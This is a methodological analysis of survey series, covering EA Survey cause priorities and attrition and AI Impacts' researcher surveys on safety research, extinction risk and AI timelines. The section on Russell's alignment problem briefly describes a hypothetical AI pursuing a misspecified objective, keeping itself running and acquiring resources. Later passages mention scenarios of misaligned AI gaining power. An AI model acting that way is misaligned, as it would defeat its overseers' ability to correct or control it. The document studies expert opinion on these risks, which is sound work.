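The organisers also compared the 2019, 2020 and 2022 ratings within each of the two engagement groups. AI's rating rose in both, which growth in the share of highly engaged respondents can't explain.

But engagement is an awkward trait to hold constant. Someone who becomes worried about AI, takes a job at an AI safety organisation and then reports high engagement has changed their mind, but the decomposition counts part of that change as a change in who answered the survey. The scale also gives conferences, coaching and jobs as its examples, which are easier to get for people who favour the same causes as the movement's institutions. One reader of the 2022 results objected that people who work on global health outside effective altruist organisations can be just as committed and still count as less engaged.

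### Members who change their minds

Average concern can rise because members change their minds, because newcomers arrive already concerned, or because unconcerned members leave or stop answering. Researchers can observe changes of mind directly only by surveying the same people repeatedly, in a panel.

The EA Survey has been used once, on a small scale, to track how the same people's views on AI changed. *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time* (Hurford and Barnett, 2017) matched 184 people who had answered in both 2015 and 2017, using scrambled email addresses to keep them anonymous. Between the two surveys, 36 of them (19.57%) raised AI to a top or near-top priority and 7 (3.8%) lowered it from that level, a net gain of 29 people, or 16% of the group. If people had been equally likely to move in either direction, a split that uneven would almost never happen by chance. Far-future causes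 other than AI also gained a net 14 people. Global poverty lost a net 8, which could easily be chance.

This is the best evidence in the series that individual effective altruists came to give AI higher priority. But it comes from only 184 of the 2,904 people who took the survey in 2015. Those 184 gave an email address both times and were still interested in the movement two years later. The group therefore excludes people who had lost interest, perhaps because of the movement's growing focus on AI.

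Few respondents can be followed for long, because many don't give an email address or later use a new one. Of the 2015 respondents who gave an address, the organisers could match 16% in 2017 and 15% in 2018. According to Rethink Priorities' *Engagement*, the average respondent can be followed over only 1.3 surveys. The write-ups of the 2019 to 2024 waves compare separate samples, so no published results follow the same people through the years when AI risk caught up with global health as a priority.

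In 2019 the organisers tried another approach and asked people whether the cause they had most prioritised when they first became involved was different from the one they prioritised now. Of the 1,944 who answered, 42% said it was. Among those who had changed and named their old cause, 57% had started with global poverty and 11% with climate change. About 54% of those who had changed now favoured the long-term future and existential risk.

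People who changed cause after joining the movement mostly moved toward the long-term future. When respondents could pick only one group of causes, 55% of those who chose the long-term future had changed cause since joining, compared with 16% of those who chose global poverty. This suggests that many longtermists, but far fewer supporters of global poverty, came to their cause after joining.

The question has several weaknesses:

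- It relies on memory. A longtermist who has heard many stories of people coming round from global poverty may remember their own past that way. A later survey shows how shaky such recollections could be. In the winter of 2023–24, respondents recalled being less satisfied with the community a year earlier than respondents had said they were at the time. Some of that difference may come from different people answering, or from satisfaction falling further after the first survey.
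- It didn't ask where people had moved to. Rethink Charity inferred this from the forced-choice question, in which AI was only one part of the long-term future. A move from nuclear security to AI would count as a change of cause, although the person had been a longtermist throughout.
- It gives no dates. Respondents who had changed cause had been involved for 3.6 years on average, and the change could have come at any point in that time.
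- It leaves out everyone who had gone. Suppose 100 people join for global poverty, 30 switch to AI, 30 quit and 40 stay as they were. The survey finds 70 people, and 43% of them have switched, although only 30% of those who joined ever did.

### Newcomers who arrive concerned

Early on, newcomers probably lowered the average rating for AI. Hurford and Barnett found that close to half of the 2017 respondents who had joined by 2013 rated AI as the top or near-top priority, and that support was lower among those who had joined later. This pattern fits the popular story that people join because of global poverty and come to care about AI over time. It would also appear if nobody changed their mind but early members who didn't care about AI left. The matched group suggests that changes of mind explain at least part of the pattern.

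By 2022 the pattern had changed. With engagement, age and several other traits held constant, people who had joined more recently generally rated causes higher, except for animal welfare. Newcomers may have begun to arrive more concerned about AI, but they rated nearly everything higher, so this is weak evidence of a particular interest in AI. In 2019, 45% of those who chose the long-term future had the same top cause as when they joined, which suggests that a sizeable group needed no persuading.

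### The unconcerned who leave

People leaving EA could have a larger effect than changes in the engagement mix because so many leave. The organisers compared the number of people who took the early surveys with the number who said in 2018 that they had joined by the time of those surveys. They estimated that about 60% of members remain after four or five years. So roughly 40% of the people who could have answered in 2019 may have left by 2024.

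Suppose 47% of everyone in 2019 rated AI top or near-top, which is about what the survey found, but only 30% of those who later left did. Among the people who stayed, the share would be (47 − 0.4 × 30) / 0.6, or 58%. The share would therefore rise by 11 points, half the rise the survey recorded, without anyone changing their mind. The 30% is invented, since nobody has surveyed the people who left on this question.

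Departures can't fully explain the increase, however, because they can raise the share of concerned respondents but not the number. Between 900 and 1,000 people rated AI a top or near-top priority in 2019, and about 1,300 did in 2024, although fewer people answered overall. The extra 300 or more must be members who had changed their minds, newcomers, or people the earlier survey had missed.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA 2021), which runs several of the movement's central projects, found that 50–70% of the people who engaged with its projects in 2020 did so again in 2021. It could still find 95.3% of the employees of effective altruist organisations who had attended one of its online conferences. The gap is partly due to method, because CEA traced the employees by hand and mostly matched everyone else by email address. Even so, employees very probably do stay more often, and highly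 engaged people rate AI higher.

The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to the movement, gave people a new reason to go in November 2022. Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024), in *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, report on a survey from December 2023 and January 2024. Over the previous year, 39% of respondents had become at least slightly less engaged and 29% more engaged. Average satisfaction with the community was 6.77 out of 10, down from 6.99 just after the collapse. Some respondents had cut back further:

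- 31% had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas
- 6.8% had stopped using the movement's online spaces
- 5.5% had stopped attending its events
- 2.5% had stopped donating

These figures probably understate the withdrawal. As *Announcing surveys on community health, causes, and harassment* explains, the organisers emailed this survey to earlier respondents who had agreed to receive further surveys, and people who had cut their ties were unlikely to reply. People who drop the label can still take the EA Survey itself. In 2017, at least, respondents were told to answer yes to the screening question if they broadly agreed with the ideas, even if they disliked the name. But people who no longer visit the Forum or read the newsletter may never see the link to the survey.

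Most of the evidence suggests that these departures raised AI's average. Among respondents who gave a reason for being dissatisfied, 16% said an excessive focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism was a very important reason, and 22% said the same of how the movement prioritises causes. An earlier survey about FTX also found that members who favoured near-term causes were less satisfied than longtermists. Departures could also have lowered the average, since people who work on AI safety can stop calling themselves effective altruists and keep their jobs, but none of these surveys measures how often that happens.

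The number of people rating each cause fell from about 3,000 in 2022 to about 1,850 in 2024. If the drop had come mostly from supporters of near-term causes, average agreement that effects on the very long-term future matter most should have risen along with AI's rating, because people who agree with that statement tend to rate AI higher. Instead, agreement fell by about 0.1 on a five-point scale while AI's rating rose. The share rating global health top or near-top was also higher in 2024 than in 2019, which is hard to explain if many of its supporters had left, although a general rise in ratings could have hidden some departures.

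So the departures after FTX probably inflated the rise in AI's ratings since 2022, but there is no sign that they caused most of it. Matching the people who answered in both 2022 and 2024 would show whether those who stayed had raised their own ratings of AI. To learn how those who left differed, the organisers could compare the 2022 ratings of people who gave an address that year and came back with those of people who gave one and didn't.

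## Building the AI researcher series, 2016 to 2024

The researcher survey is easier to compare across years than the EA Survey because its questions have changed less. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions in the 2023 wave were identical to those of 2016 and 2022. It is harder to work out how many people are behind each figure, because the organisers keep the survey short by giving each respondent a random selection of the questions, and they test different wordings on different random groups. Of the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey, only 675 said how fast they would like AI to progress. Because that question was assigned at random, those 675 should have much the same views as the others.

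The numbers in brackets in the table show how many people answered each item, where the sources give this. A dash means the wave didn't include the question or the text of the sources gives no figure. The 2024 column relies on Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site that covered the results after AI Impacts published them in September 2026. Anyone quoting a 2024 figure should check it against AI Impacts' own report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

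| Item | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Want more AI safety research | 49% (167) | 68% (263) | 70% (1,329) | 72% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, median chance | 5% | 5% (559) | 5% (2,704) | – |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, mean chance | – | 14% (559) | 9% (2,704) | – |
| Give that outcome at least a 10% chance | – | 48% (559) | 38% (2,704) | – |
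| Extinction or disempowerment, median chance | – | – (149) | 5% (1,321) | 10% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, mean chance | – | – (149) | 16.2% (1,321) | 18.3% |
| Rate Russell's problem at least "very important" | – | – | 54% (1,322) | – |
| Concerned about false information | – | – | 86% (1,345) | 83% |
| Concerned about manipulation of public opinion | – | – | 79% (1,345) | 77% |
| Concerned about AI with the wrong goals (two scenarios) | – | – | 30–71% (1,345) | 46% and 43% |
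| Prefer slower progress | – | – | 35% (675) | 34% |
| Prefer "much slower" progress | – | – | 5% (675) | 9% |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2059 or 2060 | 2047 (1,714) | 2042 |
| Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 (774) | 2098 |

### Support for more safety research

The survey defines AI safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable. Respondents choose among five answers, from "much less" to "much more" priority than now. The share answering "more" or "much more" rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022. Only 167 people answered in 2016 and 263 in 2022, so part of the rise could be due to chance differences in who replied.

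For two separate samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two shares is

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p is the share in each wave and n is the number of people who answered the item. For 2016 and 2022, this gives

1.96 × √( 0.49 × 0.51/167 + 0.68 × 0.32/263 ) = 1.96 × √( 0.00150 + 0.00083 ) ≈ 0.094

The rise is therefore 19 points, plus or minus 9.4, or roughly 10 to 28. It is very unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain. Calculating the margin of error from the total number of respondents in each wave (352 and 738) would understate it as 6.2 points.

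From 2022 to 2023 the share rose by another 2 points, with a margin of 6.2, so the interval runs from about −4 to +8. Chance alone could have produced the rise, but the data don't show that opinion stood still, because the interval also includes an increase of 8 points. Portfolio doesn't report how many people answered this item in 2024, but even if all 1,580 respondents did, the margin on the 2-point rise from 2023 would be 3.3 points. The combined rise from 2022 to 2024 is 4 points, with a margin of at least 6.1. Only the increase before 2022 is clearly larger than sampling error.

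The survey has no wave between 2016 and 2022, so it can't show when in that period the increase happened. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey can't establish this either, because they asked a different question. They report in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted AI safety prioritised more, the same share that the researcher survey found in 2022. It's possible that most of the shift came before 2019, but Zhang and colleagues described AI safety as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy", and better at doing what their operators intend. Someone who works on making image recognition more reliable could count that as safety, and a broader definition may well attract more support.

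Zhang and colleagues report 2016 support for safety research as 47%, while Grace and colleagues report 49%, a difference of about three people out of 167. Starting from 47%, the rise to 2022 would be 21 points, with an interval of 12 to 30, so the conclusion that support rose still holds. But a 2-point discrepancy is as large as either of the later changes between waves. Another 2016 result also differs between papers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the original paper on that wave, reports that 65% of respondents thought progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it than in the first, while Grace and colleagues report 67%.

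### The chance of an extremely bad outcome

The survey asks about the likelihood of a catastrophe in two main ways. In one, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The survey gives human extinction as an example of the worst one. Nearly everyone gets this question, which makes it the most precise risk item in the series. Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question in 2019, and their results are in the third column.

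| Long-run effect of HLMI | 2016 median | 2019 median (Zhang and colleagues) | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 25% | 27% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 16% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 2% | 5% | 9% |

The typical researcher in the survey became less hopeful between 2016 and 2023 without giving extinction a higher chance. The median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, and the median for an "on balance bad" outcome had risen from 10% to 15% by 2023. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. These medians need not add up to 100%, although the means do.

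The median can stay the same while many answers change, because it depends only on the middle answer. It stays at 5%, for example, if people who used to say 50% now say 20%. Something like this seems to have happened between 2022 and 2023, when the mean probability given to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9% and the share of researchers giving it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, the margin of error on the fall in that share is 4.5 points, so the true drop was probably between 5 and 15 points.

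The fall in the mean is also too large to be chance. The margin of error for a mean depends on how widely the answers are spread, which the text doesn't report, but the spread has an upper limit. Answers between 0% and 100% with a given mean are most spread out when everyone says either 0% or 100%. Even then, the margin on the difference between the two waves would be 3.1 points, and the mean fell by 5 points.

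Grace and colleagues report that the average probability researchers gave to extreme outcomes, good and bad together, fell slightly during that period, so opinion moved towards the middle rather than simply becoming more optimistic. In 2023, 58% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, as did 48% of those who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

The portfolio has no 2024 result for this item. That figure would be the most useful one to look up in the full 2024 report, because it would show whether the fall after 2022 continued or reversed.

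### Extinction and disempowerment

The other approach is to ask directly about extinction or disempowerment. Between 2023 and 2024, the median answer doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. A small shift in answers could double the median because people tend to answer in round numbers and 47% of respondents had already answered 10% or more in 2023.

Portfolio doesn't provide the figures needed to tell whether the rise in the mean is more than chance. If half of the 2024 respondents who answered an extinction question got this wording, as in 2023, and answers typically lie 20 to 25 points from the mean, the margin of error would be around 2 points, about the same as the rise.

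The share of people giving a high probability allows a better test. In 2023, the organisers used three wordings of the extinction question. The second was about humans losing control of advanced AI, and the third covered only the next 100 years.

| Wording in 2023 | People answering | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
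| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Grace and colleagues describe the last column as "at least" 10% in one place and "greater than" 10% in another. "At least" must be right, because the median answer to the second question wording was exactly 10%, and it would have been higher if 51% of respondents had answered above 10%.

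In 2023, 46.5% of these 2,637 people gave at least 10%, with each wording weighted by its number of answers. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 51% of 1,489 people did so across three versions of the question. The rise is about 4.5 points, with a margin of error of 3.2, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. The pooled mean rose from about 16.6% to 18.2%. These comparisons assume that the 2024 survey used the same three wordings. The proportion of answers to each wording hardly matters, since weighting the wordings equally in 2023 would have given 46.3%.

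Researchers' estimates of the risk therefore seem to have risen in 2024, though by much less than the doubled median suggests. That year, 26% of them put the risk at 25% or higher. It is unclear whether the increase made up for the earlier fall, because the fall was in answers to a different question.

### Russell's alignment problem

Since 2016, the survey has also presented an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell argues that a system pursues the objective people have written down, which usually leaves out some of the things they care about. If a highly capable system can do better on its objective by pushing the omitted things to extremes, it will often do so. A system told only to shorten a hospital's waiting list could, for instance, send patients home while they are still ill. Russell summarizes the problem as "you get exactly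 what you ask for, not what you want". He adds that such a system would try to keep itself running and acquire resources, since both help it achieve its objective.

Respondents then say whether the argument points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on the problem today, and how hard the problem is. For the last two questions, they compare it with other problems in AI. In 2023, 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, while 14% thought it unimportant or not a real problem. A majority (57%) also considered it harder than other problems. But only 31% thought working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems, and 30% thought it less valuable.

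Grace and colleagues say that researchers rated the problem as more important, more urgent and harder in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. They show the earlier shares only in charts and don't give the size of these changes in the text. The rise in importance fits the growing support for safety research over the same period. The baseline for the questions on value and difficulty, like the one for the safety research question, shifts over time because the other problems in AI have changed too.

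### Concern about particular scenarios

In 2023, 1,345 researchers rated how much concern each of eleven AI scenarios deserves over the next 30 years. The published percentages combine answers of "substantial" and "extreme" concern. False information ranked highest (86%), followed by manipulation of public opinion (79%). Next were dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%), authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73%), and worsening economic inequality (71%).

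In 2024 the figures were 83% for false information, 77% for manipulation, and between 69% and 72% for the other three. Inequality might have risen by a point, but the other four fell slightly. The 2-point fall for manipulation is within sampling error however many people answered. The 3-point fall for false information is borderline, because the margin is about 3.2 points if half of the 2024 respondents got the question, as in 2023, and 2.6 if all of them did. Several small falls together don't add much evidence, because the same people rated all the scenarios. A slightly less worried sample, or one that chose the top two answers less often, would lower most of the ratings at once.

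Two scenarios involve AI with the wrong goals. In one, a powerful system causes a catastrophe because its goals are "not set right". In the other, systems pursuing the wrong goals gain great power and leave people with less say in decisions. In 2024, 46% of respondents considered the first scenario worthy of substantial or extreme concern, and 43% said the same of the second. Grace and colleagues show the 2023 shares in a chart. In the text, they report only that every scenario exceeded 30%, and neither of these two is among the five that reached 71% or more. Without the exact 2023 figures, we cannot tell whether concern about misaligned AI rose or fell.

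The ranking of the scenarios is more informative than the change over one year. Far more researchers are concerned about false information than about AI with the wrong goals, even though about half of those who answered an extinction question in 2024 put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. A researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about deepfakes, which already exist.

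### The preferred pace of progress

In the question on pace, respondents say what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

| Preferred pace | 2023 (675 people) | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% | 9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | About 25% |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 29% |
| Somewhat or much faster | 38.4% | 34% |

The share choosing "much slower" nearly doubled to 9%, but the total share choosing any "slower" answer didn't grow, going from 35% to 34%. The increase in "much slower" would be beyond sampling error if about 300 or more people answered the question in 2024. At least that many probably did, because about 380 would have answered if the question went to the same fraction of respondents as in 2023. Even so, the 9% would represent only about 35 researchers.

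The 2024 shares for slower, current and faster add up to 97%. Rounding can't explain a 3-point gap, so either some people gave another answer or one of the figures in the press report is wrong. If the missing 3% had no preference, leaving them out would put "slower" at 35%, the same as in 2023.

This question also measures optimism rather than support for a policy, since someone could feel better about the future if AI slowed down and still oppose a law to slow it.

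### Expectations about the arrival of advanced AI

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive often appear next to the risk estimates, and they have changed more than anything else in the survey. The year with a 50% chance of HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then became 13 years earlier in 2023 (using the later calculation of the 2022 figure) and another five years earlier in 2024. Portfolio describes the change since 2016 as a drop from 45 years to 18. Eight of those 27 years are the time that passed between the surveys, and the other 19 are the change in the forecast year.

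The survey also asks when machines could do every occupation, which it calls full automation of labour. The forecast date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 66 years earlier by 2024. For 15 of the 18 individual tasks already included in 2016, forecasts in the recent waves were later. Both broad forecasts have moved earlier since 2022, but they haven't both been moving earlier since 2016.

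Expecting AI sooner doesn't necessarily mean expecting it to be more dangerous. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, while the average probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell by 5 percentage points.

Researchers' views on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI does nearly all research and speeds up its own improvement, have barely changed. In both 2016 and 2023, 29% considered the argument for it likely or quite likely to be broadly correct. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median researcher gave an 80% chance that technological progress would dramatically speed up within 30 years of HLMI. Researchers also did not take other people's fears much more seriously after ChatGPT appeared. The share who thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings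 of AI research was 59% in 2022 and 55% in 2023, a difference within sampling error.

### Which items rose, fell or stood still

Sorting the results by period shows that concern didn't move in a single direction.

| Period | More concern | Less concern | No clear change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | Support for safety research; ratings of Russell's problem; lower chance of an extremely good outcome | – | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
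| 2022 to 2023 | – | Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome; share giving it at least 10% | Support for safety research; median chance of an extremely bad outcome; belief that concerns are due to misunderstandings |
| 2023 to 2024 | Share giving extinction or disempowerment at least 10%; preference for "much slower" progress | Possibly concern about false information | Support for safety research; preference for slower progress overall; concern about manipulation |

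The 2024 entries are the weakest because they depend on a press report and on guesses about how many people answered. With this many comparisons, one or two would probably be significant at the 95% level by chance.

Selected figures from the series can support opposite conclusions. The median estimate for extinction doubled in about 14 months, which could be cited as growing alarm, while the share giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell by ten points, which could be cited as the opposite. Both figures are in the published results, but they come from different questions and different years. Support for safety research did rise from 49% to 72%, but nearly all of that increase came before 2022, and it doesn't measure how likely researchers think a catastrophe is.

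Combining answers to two different questions can produce a misleading trend. In the same month of 2023, respondents to the same survey gave a mean of 9% for an extremely bad outcome and 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment. Comparing that 9% with the 2024 mean of 18.3% for extinction or disempowerment would make the perceived risk appear to have doubled in a little over a year. Combining the 2022 mean of 14% for an extremely bad outcome with the later means for extinction or disempowerment would show a steady rise from 14% to 16.2% to 18.3%, even though the mean for an extremely bad outcome fell to 9% in 2023.

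## Checking whether wording or calculation produced the change among researchers

Most changes between waves of the researcher survey are small, at a few percentage points on the risk items and between 1 and 13 years on the date of HLMI. Changes of that size could come from how the organisers phrase a question or how they combine thousands of answers into one figure. The survey includes tests of its wording, and the organisers publish anonymised answers, so other analysts can redo the calculations.

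### Giving random halves different wordings

In a split-sample test, the organisers divide respondents at random and give each half a different version of a question. The halves should hold the same opinions on average, so if their answers differ by more than sampling error, the wording is the cause. Comparing two waves of a survey can't isolate the effect of wording in this way, because both the respondents and the state of AI have changed in between.

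Split samples also let the organisers change a question and still compare answers with earlier surveys, provided that half of the respondents see the old wording. They did this in 2023 with the definition of AI safety research. The old definition gave four examples: making machine learning easier for people to interpret, studying long-term existential risks, formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification), and policy research. Half of the 2023 respondents also saw a fifth example, finding and reducing bias in AI models, which could have appealed to people who worry about discrimination but not about extinction. Grace and colleagues found no significant difference between the halves (p = 0.56), whose average answers were 0.03 standard deviations apart, and combined them.

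The test rules out a large effect but not a small one. With about 665 people in each half and support near 70%, the margin of error on the difference in support between the halves is 4.9 points. The new example could have changed support by 4 points without the test detecting it. Since only half of the respondents saw the example, a 4-point effect would have moved the combined figure by 2 points, which is the whole change in support between 2022 and 2023.

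### Dates that depend on the question

The largest wording effects in the survey are in the forecasts. HLMI is about every task, while full automation of labour is about every occupation. The forecast dates for the two are more than 50 years apart in every wave. They ought to be close, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job.

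| Wave | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap | HLMI date compared with previous wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 1 year earlier |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 13 years earlier |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 5 years earlier |

Even the smallest gap is more than four times the largest change in the HLMI date. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before respondents estimate when full automation will happen, they also estimate when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) will be automated, and name a job they expect to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about that job first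 may well lead them to give a later date for full automation.

The gap affects the trend because it changes between waves. It shrank from 104 years in 2022 to 56 in 2024, so the date for full automation moved 48 years further than the date for HLMI. Between 2016 and 2022 the two dates moved in opposite directions, though the full automation dates come from at most 97 people in 2016 and 202 in 2022.

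The answer format also affects the forecasts. Half of the respondents say how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance that it arrives within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023, respondents asked for years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while those asked for probabilities gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 34 years. This 17-year gap between random halves of the same sample is larger than the 13-year change in the forecast between the 2022 and 2023 waves.

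The wording has a large effect on the date in any one wave, but it can't explain the 13-year shift towards earlier forecasts after 2022, because the organisers split respondents evenly between the two formats in both waves. Grace and colleagues also compared the waves using only the fixed-probability answers, with the most extreme ones trimmed, and found that the expected wait for HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022, with a confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years. Even the fixed-years half of the 2023 sample forecast a wait of 34 years, compared with 37 years in the combined forecast of the full 2022 sample.

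The direction of a trend can depend on which probability is compared. The forecast year for reaching a 10% chance of HLMI was 2025 in the 2016 wave, 2029 in the 2022 wave and 2027 in the 2023 wave. Between the 2016 and 2023 waves, the 10% date moved 2 years later, while the 50% date moved 14 years earlier.

### The three extinction questions

Each respondent who reaches the extinction question gets one of three versions at random. All three ask for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differ in the cause and the deadline.

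| Version | Cause in the question | Deadline | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | None | The broadest estimate, covering any route to the outcome |
| Control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | Restricts the cause to loss of control, so deliberate misuse should not count |
| Century | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | Excludes catastrophes in the more distant future |

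The control and century versions each describe part of what the general version covers, so a consistent respondent can't give either of them a higher probability than the general version. In 2023 the century version's mean was 14.4%, below the general version's 16.2%, which suggests that researchers see nearly nine-tenths of the risk in the next hundred years. But the control version's mean was 19.4%, 3.2 points above the general version's. If answers typically lie 20 to 25 points from the mean, the margin of error on that gap is about 2 points, so it probably isn't due to chance. Perhaps people find a specific cause easier to imagine. The gap is larger than the 2.1-point rise in the general version's mean between 2023 and 2024.

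AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by Katja Grace, gives medians of 5% for the general version and 10% for the control version in both 2022 and 2023. Anyone who quoted the general version for 2022 and the control version for 2023 could report that researchers' median estimate had doubled in a year, even though neither median had changed.

Combining the versions can also create a trend when opinion hasn't changed. In 2022, 149 people answered the general version and 162 the control version. In 2023 the organisers added the century version and gave the general one to half the respondents. If people in 2022 had answered each version as people did in 2023, the combined share giving at least 10% would still have fallen from 49% in 2022 to 46.5% in 2023.

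Some critics think the questions are too vague to measure anything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part in the survey and later regretted it, complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions mention human extinction without specifying a mechanism, and that the scenarios leave unclear what the AI could do and when. The control version does name a broad mechanism and the century version sets a deadline, and respondents' estimates are still substantial for both. But no version describes the AI's capabilities, and Grace concedes that it isn't clear which catastrophes respondents have in mind. Some wrote about outcomes other than extinction. This vagueness could affect the trend in reported concern as well as its level, because people who read the same words in 2016 and 2024 may have pictured different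 systems and disasters.

### What respondents answered just before

Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability given to an extremely bad long-run outcome from HLMI fell from 14% to 9%. The question had the same wording in both waves, but the questions before it had changed. According to AI Impacts, half of the 2023 respondents had already rated a list of dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, when extinction first came up. That list appears to have been new in 2023. Rating deepfakes and rigged elections first may make extinction seem remote by comparison, or it may put respondents in a gloomier mood.

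If the list explained the whole fall, the people who saw it would have averaged 4% while the others stayed at 14%. That would be a very large effect for a list of scenarios, though other questions were also new that year. The organisers assigned the list at random, so anyone can measure its effect by comparing the two halves in the public data.

### How a median can double

People tend to give probabilities in round numbers, so few answers fall between 5% and 10%. Suppose 53 of 100 researchers put the risk of extinction at 5% or less, with many at exactly 5%, and the other 47 put it at 10% or more. The median, which lies halfway between the 50th and 51st answers in order of size, is 5%. If four people then raise their answers from 5% to 10%, there are 49 low answers and 51 high ones, so the median doubles to 10%. The mean rises by 0.2 percentage points (4 × 5 / 100).

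The real figures are similar. In 2023, 47% of those who got the general version gave at least 10%, and the median was 5%. In 2024, 51% did so across the three versions combined, and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech press report, gives the median as 10%. The mean for the general version rose by only about an eighth. In 2023, 51% of those who got the control version had already given at least 10%, so its median was twice that of the general version.

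Respondents' use of round numbers also helps explain why the median probability of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI stayed at 5%. The median stays there as long as more than half of respondents give at least 5% and fewer than half give at least 10%. In 2022, 48% gave at least 10%. If 3 more people in every 100 had said 10% that year, the medians for 2016, 2022 and 2023 would have been 5%, 10% and 5%, and concern would have seemed to rise and then fall. The share of respondents who give at least a fixed probability, such as 10% or 25%, moves gradually and is a better measure of change.

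### A baseline that moves

The share of researchers who want more AI safety research has been close to 70% since 2022. The question asks about priority "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", and the current level of effort was different in each wave, so the steady share may not mean that opinion was stable.

Suppose society puts 100 units of effort into safety research, and seven in ten researchers want more, with preferred levels ranging from 120 to 180. Then effort doubles to 200. If nobody's preferred level has changed, the share wanting more falls from 70% to zero. If the share is still 70%, seven in ten must now want more than 200 units. A flat share in a growing field can therefore mean that researchers want far more safety research than they used to.

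It's uncertain how far this applies to the actual survey. Few respondents are likely to have a figure in mind, and some may answer "more" simply because they approve of safety research. They may also understand priority as a share of all AI work. If safety research doubled while the rest of AI tripled, its priority would have fallen by that measure, and a steady 70% wouldn't imply that anyone wanted more than before. The organisers could find out by asking what percentage of AI research spending should go to safety.

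The question about the preferred pace of AI progress used the current speed as its baseline. If AI progress sped up between 2023 and 2024, a researcher with a fixed ideal pace would have been more likely to choose "slower" in 2024. The share choosing a slower pace hardly changed, which could mean that researchers had become comfortable with faster progress.

### From three answers to one date

No respondent is asked to fill in a whole probability curve, so the organisers have to construct one. Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. The organisers fit a gamma distribution to these, which here gives a smooth curve, set by two numbers, that climbs from 0% towards 100% over time. They then average the curves of all N respondents, year by year:

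F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

The published date is the year t in which F(t) reaches 50%.

That year can differ from the year by which a typical researcher gives HLMI a 50% chance. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95%, 80%, 40%, 25% and 10%. The average is 50%, so the published date would be 2047. But the middle researcher gives HLMI only a 40% chance by then, and three of the five think it will probably arrive later.

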